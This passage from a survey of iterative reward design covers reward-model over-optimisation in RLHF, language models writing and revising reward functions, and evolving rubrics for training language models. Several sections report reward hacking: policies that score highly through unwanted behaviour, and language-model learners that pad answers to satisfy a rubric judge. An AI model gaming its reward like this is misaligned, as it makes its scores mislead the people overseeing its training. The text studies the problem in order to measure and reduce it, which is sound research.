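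This mistake is easy to make because the four numbers look reasonable as ratings. Most participants (83 per cent) chose rewards by asking how good each situation was, while only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Almost all (97 per cent) added rewards for intermediate conditions, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score.

Some rewards also worked much better with one algorithm than with another. In one test, the reward −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, in the same order, gave a total score of 232,055 over 5,000 training episodes with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues had picked this reward for its extreme difference, so they repeated the test with 30 new runs of each algorithm. The scores were then roughly 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller but still large gap. In a separate experiment with 5,196 reward functions, changing only the discount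 factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking of the functions, with a correlation of 0.07.

The participants' own choices showed the same problem. Among the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had earlier tried a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, though their threshold for "better" was fairly low, at a difference of 20,000, or 2 per cent of the highest conceivable total.

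For adaptive design, faulty rewards matter more than overfitting. An adaptive teacher wants to fit the reward to one learner, which does no harm unless someone later reuses the reward for another. But a reward whose best policy is wrong harms any learner that trains on it for long enough. Booth and colleagues could identify the faulty rewards only because they had the true score and could calculate the best policy on a small grid.

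### Retraining a model of what people prefer

For many tasks, such as writing a helpful answer, nobody can write down the true score. People can still say which of two answers they prefer, and a program can learn a reward from these choices. Christiano and colleagues popularised this approach in 2017. They collected new comparisons and updated the learned reward while the policy trained.

The usual reward model assigns a score $R(x,y)$ to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. Its training assumes that people prefer $y_0$ to $y_1$ with probability

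$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_0)}},$$

so a lead of 2 points corresponds to an 88 per cent chance of winning the comparison. Because people compare two answers with each other, and not one answer with the learner's usual standard, an old comparison can remain valid after the learner improves. COACH's feedback goes out of date much sooner.

A reward model is reliable only for answers like those in its training data. As training raises the policy's score, the policy produces new kinds of answer, including some that the reward model scores too highly. The score then keeps rising while people's opinion of the answers falls. This is called *over-optimisation*, and the standard remedy is to collect comparisons of the latest answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again.

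In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how well this works over four rounds. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model using reward models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human judges. In each round, it compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps on the retrained reward model. Most results are averages over eight runs.

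Retraining the small reward models over several rounds made them agree better with the large one, reduced over-optimisation and raised the policy's true score. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every variant Wolf and colleagues used. One likely reason is that each retrained model is trained only on answers from earlier policies, so the next policy can again produce answers unlike those in the training data.

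Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample, although training takes more computation with every round.

The results also depended on which policy each round started from. Wolf and colleagues compared continuing from the last policy, starting from a blend of earlier ones and returning to the original model each time. Returning to the original model was the most robust choice, though it limited how far the policy could improve. With the other choices, the policy often failed to recover from over-optimisation in an early round, because correcting the reward does not remove behaviour the policy has already learned. This is a problem for adaptive design, which never returns the learner to its original policy.

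The large reward model was also an easier teacher than a real person, because its preferences never changed and Wolf and colleagues could consult it at any time to see whether the policy had really improved. With human judges, there is no such score, so the columns for original return and constraint slack in the previous section's training log would be empty. The healthy case A and the faulty case B would then look much the same, because the designed return rises in both. To tell them apart, the teacher would have to keep asking people to compare the newest answers with older ones, and stop training if the newest began to lose while their scores still rose.

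## Language models as the teacher

More than half of the experienced people whom Booth and colleagues tested wrote a reward function whose best policy was not the intended one. A language model can instead write the reward function as code and revise it after receiving a summary of how training went. The best policy under that reward is usually still unknown, so the only way to find out what the reward does is to train a learner on it.

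### One round of Eureka

Ma and colleagues made this approach popular in 2023 with a system called Eureka. A language model gets the simulated environment's source code and a description of the task, and writes a batch of reward functions. A separate learner trains on each one. Eureka keeps the reward function whose learner does best at the task and gives the language model a record of how the value of each part of it changed during training, which the model uses to write the next batch.

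*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round from an actual run in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions. A separate learner trained on each for a million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The best learner succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best reward function, which had separate terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred, and the language model then revised it.

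The eight rewards that ranged from 0 to 89 per cent came from the same round, so their spread does not show whether revision helps. If one reward in five works, a batch of eight contains a working one 83 per cent of the time. A system that picks the best of each batch can therefore do well even if its revisions do not improve the rewards.

Eureka has no invariance constraint, so a batch can include rewards that teach the learner the wrong behavior. Eureka relies on the task's own success score to filter them out.

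### Starting again or carrying on

Eureka is not adaptive design, because it trains every learner from scratch and revises the reward only between training runs. Many of its successors also aim to produce one good reward function. *MLREF* (2026), for example, evaluates its final reward by training new policies on it for 20,000 cycles of collecting experience and updating the policy. *R^2E* (2026) keeps Eureka's evolutionary search but divides reward writing among specialised roles.

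A reward function that trains a learner from scratch has to work at every stage, from the first random movements to expert skill. In *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024) argue that this is too much to expect of one function. Their system, ROSKA, lets the learner carry its skills over to each new reward, so each reward only has to guide the learner from its current skill level. The language model thus acts as a teacher who revises the reward during training.

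ROSKA's first round is much like Eureka's:

1. The language model, GPT-4o, writes six rewards.
2. A learner trains from scratch on each for 500 epochs. The best one trains for another 2,500 and becomes the current policy, with parameters $\theta_{\text{best}}$.

Each later round starts from that policy:

1. The language model gets the current best reward and its policy's score on the original sparse reward, and writes six new rewards.
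2. For each new reward, the program mixes the current policy with random parameters $\theta_0$:
$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{best}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0.$$
It tries twelve values of $\alpha$, training each mixture for 200 epochs on the new reward and then scoring it on the original one. The first six values run evenly from 0 to 1. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict where the next trial would gain most, picks the others.
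3. The best mixture for each reward trains for 300 more epochs, and the best of the six resulting policies for another 2,500.
4. If this policy beats the current one on the original reward, it takes its place, along with its reward. Otherwise the old pair stays and the language model writes another batch.

The method mixes in random parameters because a policy that has fully adapted to one reward can be slow to adapt to another. The learner keeps all its trained parameters at $\alpha = 1$ and starts again from random ones at $\alpha = 0$. A network halfway between the two may not behave like a half-trained policy, so the program has to test each mixture.

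ExpAdaRD's teacher used a formula instead of such trials, which take up 72 per cent of ROSKA's training over five rounds. Each round after the first takes 18,700 epochs, of which 14,400 go into the search for $\alpha$. The five rounds total 80,300 epochs, still slightly fewer than the 90,000 that Eureka would need to train 30 rewards for 3,000 epochs each.

### What the learner gained by keeping its skills

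Huang and colleagues compared ROSKA with versions that always kept the same share of the old policy. The table gives the mean score on the original reward, with the standard deviation, for a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robotic hand:

| Share of the old policy kept | Ant | Humanoid | ShadowHand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.25 ± 1.31 | 7.24 ± 0.64 | 9.56 ± 2.17 |
| Half | 11.00 ± 0.71 | 8.13 ± 1.47 | 15.90 ± 2.25 |
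| All | 11.06 ± 1.13 | 6.24 ± 3.76 | 21.58 ± 5.10 |
| Chosen by search | 12.07 ± 0.60 | 9.10 ± 1.06 | 24.34 ± 2.84 |

Keeping the whole policy more than doubled the hand's score. On the humanoid, it did worse on average than starting again, and its results varied about six times as much. Searching for the right share of the policy to keep did best on all three.

Part of this gain may come from longer training. A policy kept through all five rounds has trained for up to 15,000 epochs, while each learner that starts from scratch trains for only 3,000. Training a learner for 15,000 epochs on the best first-round reward would separate the effect of longer training from the benefit of a reward that suits the learner, but the main comparisons do not include this test.

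### Old data and old value estimates

ROSKA has no stale rewards because PPO collects fresh rollouts for each update. But PPO also trains a value network, and the published algorithm specifies the mixing only for the policy. If the value network carried over unchanged, its estimates would still reflect the old reward. The trials offer some crude protection, since a mixture that is still held back by bad estimates after 200 epochs will score poorly and drop out.

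*LaRes* (2025) reuses old data, so it has to deal directly with changes to the reward function. It trains several learners at once, each on its own reward function, and stores their moves in a shared buffer. The buffer holds a reward from every function for each move. When the language model rewrites one function, the program relabels the stored moves.

Relabelling leaves the learners' old value estimates in place. *LaRes* also rescales the rewards and constrains the learners' parameters to keep a policy from collapsing after a revision. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the language model rewrites only the less successful rewards, and their learners restart from the best learner. The restarted learners therefore take on the best learner's skills and lose their own.

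### Judging the learner from video

A teacher that sees only a success rate cannot know how the learner succeeds. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid that had to push a package gently to a target. Trained with Eureka's reward, it threw the package to the target, which still counted as a success.

Their system, RDA, uses a vision-language model to split the instruction into subtasks, such as standing behind the package and keeping contact with it. After each round of training, the model uses videos of the learner to score every subtask from 0 to 1 and gives a reason for each score. A summary of these reasons guides revisions to both the reward and the subtask list. To save computing, Lee and colleagues offer the option of starting the next learners from the best policy so far.

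On four humanoid tasks, learners trained with RDA succeeded about as often as those trained with Eureka and followed the instructions better. But GPT-4.1 rated how well they followed instructions, and RDA had optimised its rewards against evaluations from a similar vision-language model, GPT-5. The two models may make the same mistakes, so the instruction-following result needs support from human raters.

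WATERFALL, which Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026), in *WATERFALL*, tested on three grid worlds and a robot arm, comes closer to a teacher working with a continuing learner. It starts with ten rewards. In the grid worlds, the learners stop for assessment after 1 million steps, after 10 million and then every 10 million:

1. A vision-language model compares videos of two learners at a time. A Swiss tournament, the system used at many chess events, decides who meets whom and produces a ranking.
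2. For each reward, the model then chooses whether to continue, give up, declare the task solved, repair the reward or add an incentive to explore.
3. Learners whose reward has changed carry on from their current policy.

The language model has to work out from the videos which behaviour is worth rewarding, without being given the goal or the true score. It also cannot see objects that the learners have not yet discovered. In environments with hidden objects, WATERFALL outperformed Eureka, which had access to the goal and the true score.

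The decision to stop is risky because the teacher alone judges whether training has worked. Triantafyllidis and colleagues checked all eleven rewards on which WATERFALL had stopped. Ten met their standard, which required at least 80 per cent of the learners trained on a reward to complete the task in at least half of their latest attempts. Two versions without tournaments reported success after 1 million and 20 million steps, although neither had solved the task.

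WATERFALL provides less evidence about frequent revision. In one grid world, it stopped at the second assessment, so no reward had changed more than once. A version that never revised its rewards stayed at zero. One well-timed correction may therefore matter a great deal, even if the teacher does not have to keep adjusting the reward as the learner progresses.

Chang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Master Skill Learning with Policy-Grounded Synergy of LLM-based Reward Shaping and Exploring* that a learner can get stuck in a local optimum if a language model designs its rewards only around the goal, without an exploration mechanism. ExpAdaRD's teacher has the same difficulty with actions the learner never tries.

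### Training the teacher on the learner's results

In all the systems described so far, the language model never changes. Each trial requires a full training run, but its result affects only the next prompt or the choice of reward function. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) also train the teacher in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*. Their method, DERL, uses a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters as the *proposer*.

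The proposer combines a few ready-made measurements into a formula. For a text-based household game, $g_1$ records whether the learner completed the task, and $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$ give the average quality of its steps in the first, middle and last third of the run. One example is

$$R = g_1 + g_2\cdot\frac{g_3}{2} - \frac{g_4}{3}.$$

A successful run with scores of 0.5, 1 and 0 for the three parts earns 1.25.

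The proposer writes several formulas, and a learner trains on each. DERL then measures how often each learner succeeds on validation tasks it did not train on. Suppose four learners succeed 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the time. DERL subtracts the mean of 55 and divides by the standard deviation of 11.2, giving about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. It uses these numbers as advantages in a policy-gradient update of the proposer, which becomes more likely to write formulas like the third and fourth. This is another two-level problem, but DERL treats each training run as a single sample and does not calculate how the learner would respond to a small change in the reward.

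The basic version restarts the learner from the same model for every formula and ends with one fixed reward. The full version divides training into rounds. In each round, the new learners start from the best policy of the previous one, and the method ends with a *sequence* of rewards. The table shows success rates in the household game ALFWorld and the science simulation ScienceWorld:

| Test | Reward for success only | DERL, one fixed reward | DERL, sequence of rewards |
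|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar settings | 76.6% | 91.0% | 91.8% |
| ALFWorld, new settings | 71.1% | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| ALFWorld, new kinds of task | 29.7% | 65.0% | 76.4% |
| ScienceWorld, familiar settings | 21.1% | 47.7% | 98.2% |
| ScienceWorld, new settings | 13.7% | 43.0% | 95.3% |
| ScienceWorld, new kinds of task | 10.9% | 30.1% | 31.3% |

For the final test, Cheng and colleagues trained a new learner on the rewards from an earlier learner's training, keeping their original order and the time spent on each. ExpAdaRD lacks a control in which one learner gets the rewards designed for another, and this test is close to one. In ScienceWorld, a sequence of three of these reused rewards doubled the success rate in familiar settings. A reward that changes over time can evidently help a lot without being fitted to the individual learner.

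Two things limit this conclusion. All the learners started from the same model, so a reward sequence that suited one probably suited the others. The fixed reward and the sequence also came from separate searches, and the search for the fixed reward may have found a poor one. The proposer receives the same instruction every time and has no access to the learner's policy, so it can adapt only through the validation scores.

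The gains were much smaller on mathematics problems, where success is easy to check. Models trained only on the MATH problem set scored 59.1 per cent on that set with the plain reward for correct answers, 60.5 with the fixed DERL reward and 60.9 with the sequence.

### Which design choices help

These systems differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences matter. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that rebuilds 14 methods from shared code. The study compared six published ones on up to 21 simulated control tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight.

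REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards instead of only the best one, performed best overall. It did worse only on the two humanoid tasks, where RDA outperformed it. No other method was consistently better than the rest. The sixth method, CARD, used about a tenth of the training and performed worse, though by less than one might expect.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. They used nine tasks, with five runs of each combination. Four choices clearly helped:

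- testing the policy from the moment in training when it earned most under its own reward, instead of the final policy
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- keeping the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

The test found no clear benefit across tasks from *warm starting*, which means starting each learner from the best policy found so far. This fits ROSKA's results, where copying the whole policy helped one robot greatly and harmed another. The two strongest methods in the study, ERA-S and ERA-U, do use warm starts, but their warm starts come from RDA, and none of the 24 configurations that led to ERA-U removed them. REvolve, which came third, trains every learner from scratch.

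Extra rounds of revision brought diminishing returns. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. A separate test with Eureka compared having the language model write 16 candidate rewards at once with having it revise them over several rounds. The choice made little difference on seven of ten tasks. On three harder tasks, a single round did worst, so feedback helped there.

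Revision did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmarks' own rewards, either. On the robot-arm tasks, the average EPIC distance between the two rose slightly over five rounds. This distance also had almost no correlation with performance. The weak correlation is unsurprising because EPIC cannot measure learning speed, but it means that closeness to an expert's reward is a poor way to judge a language model's revisions.

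The vision-language judge was least accurate on policies with high benchmark scores, where its ratings were off by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice its error on other policies. A teacher that relies on such a judge gets its least accurate ratings late in training, when it has to tell a good policy from a very good one.

### High scores from strange behaviour

Two of the study's authors also watched 257 short clips of trained policies, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated whether each policy completed its task and whether it did so naturally, meaning in the way they would have expected.

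The humanoid tasks gave the worst results. Of 67 clips of walking and crawling, 9 earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all 9 unnatural. The benchmark was partly at fault, because two hand-written policies, one hopping backwards and one rocking in place, earned about as much. In another task, a robot arm meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

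The problem looks less common across all tasks. Of the 75 clips that the raters judged largely complete, 11 (15 per cent) were clearly unnatural. But this figure excludes many of the strangest cases, because the raters often did not count a flailing humanoid as walking.

The study had only two raters, both of them authors, and is too small to show how often this happens. They both rated only 24 of the same clips for completion and 17 for naturalness, and they agreed less about naturalness. But the humanoid and scratching examples don't depend much on these percentages. They show that a teacher can succeed by its own measure when it revises a reward and still produce behaviour that nobody would want, because the measure leaves out how the learner should move or how hard it may press.

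### Revising a rubric while a language model trains

Language models can be the learners too. When no program can check an answer, the reward often comes from a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a second language model uses to score each response. The criteria for medical advice might include naming the likely cause and explaining when to see a doctor.

A fixed rubric becomes less informative as the learner improves. Suppose two responses meet all four criteria, but one contains an invented dosage. Both score 1, so the reward doesn't favor the accurate one. If the teacher adds a fifth criterion against invented facts, the accurate response still scores 1 and the other drops to 0.8.

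*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method that revises the rubric during reinforcement learning. It compares pairs of responses and draws new criteria from their differences, to catch errors that the existing rubric misses and good qualities that appear only as the learner improves. Models trained with it scored up to 8 percentage points higher than models trained on human-written rubrics alone, on tests that included AlpacaEval, which measures instruction following, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

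These gains do not show that the learner exploited its rubric less, because a model can answer more science questions correctly and still pad its responses with phrases that satisfy the judge. To measure exploitation, researchers would have to score the responses on criteria not used in training, preferably with human judges, and check whether those scores kept pace with the training reward. Wolf and colleagues found that retraining reward models on fresh comparisons reduced a similar problem but did not remove it.

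In *EvoLM* (2026), the program that writes the rubrics also learns during training. It trains on pairs of responses to the same question and has to write criteria that score the better one higher. Some pairs combine a response from earlier in training with one from later, and the method treats the later one as better. The two are easy to tell apart when they come from distant points in training, and the task gets harder as the gap narrows.

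This avoids the need for human comparisons, but it assumes that the learner is improving. If the learner starts to exploit the rubric, its later responses will contain more of the exploit, and the rubric writer will learn to reward it. Another kind of pair treats a response written with the rubric in view as better than one written without it. This carries a similar risk, because a model that can see the rubric may just write to meet its criteria. A third kind tests whether the rubric can be used to identify a response that addresses the question, which offers some protection against irrelevant answers but not against bad answers that are polished.

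*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) improves rubrics before training begins by comparing rival rubrics on synthetic pairs of responses and discouraging unnecessary criteria. Its rubrics led to better results in later reinforcement learning. But it revises a separate rubric for every question, which takes a lot of computation over many rounds, and it depends on a language model that may misjudge responses it cannot verify, such as complex code. Running the code would provide a check that does not depend on how persuasive the response is.
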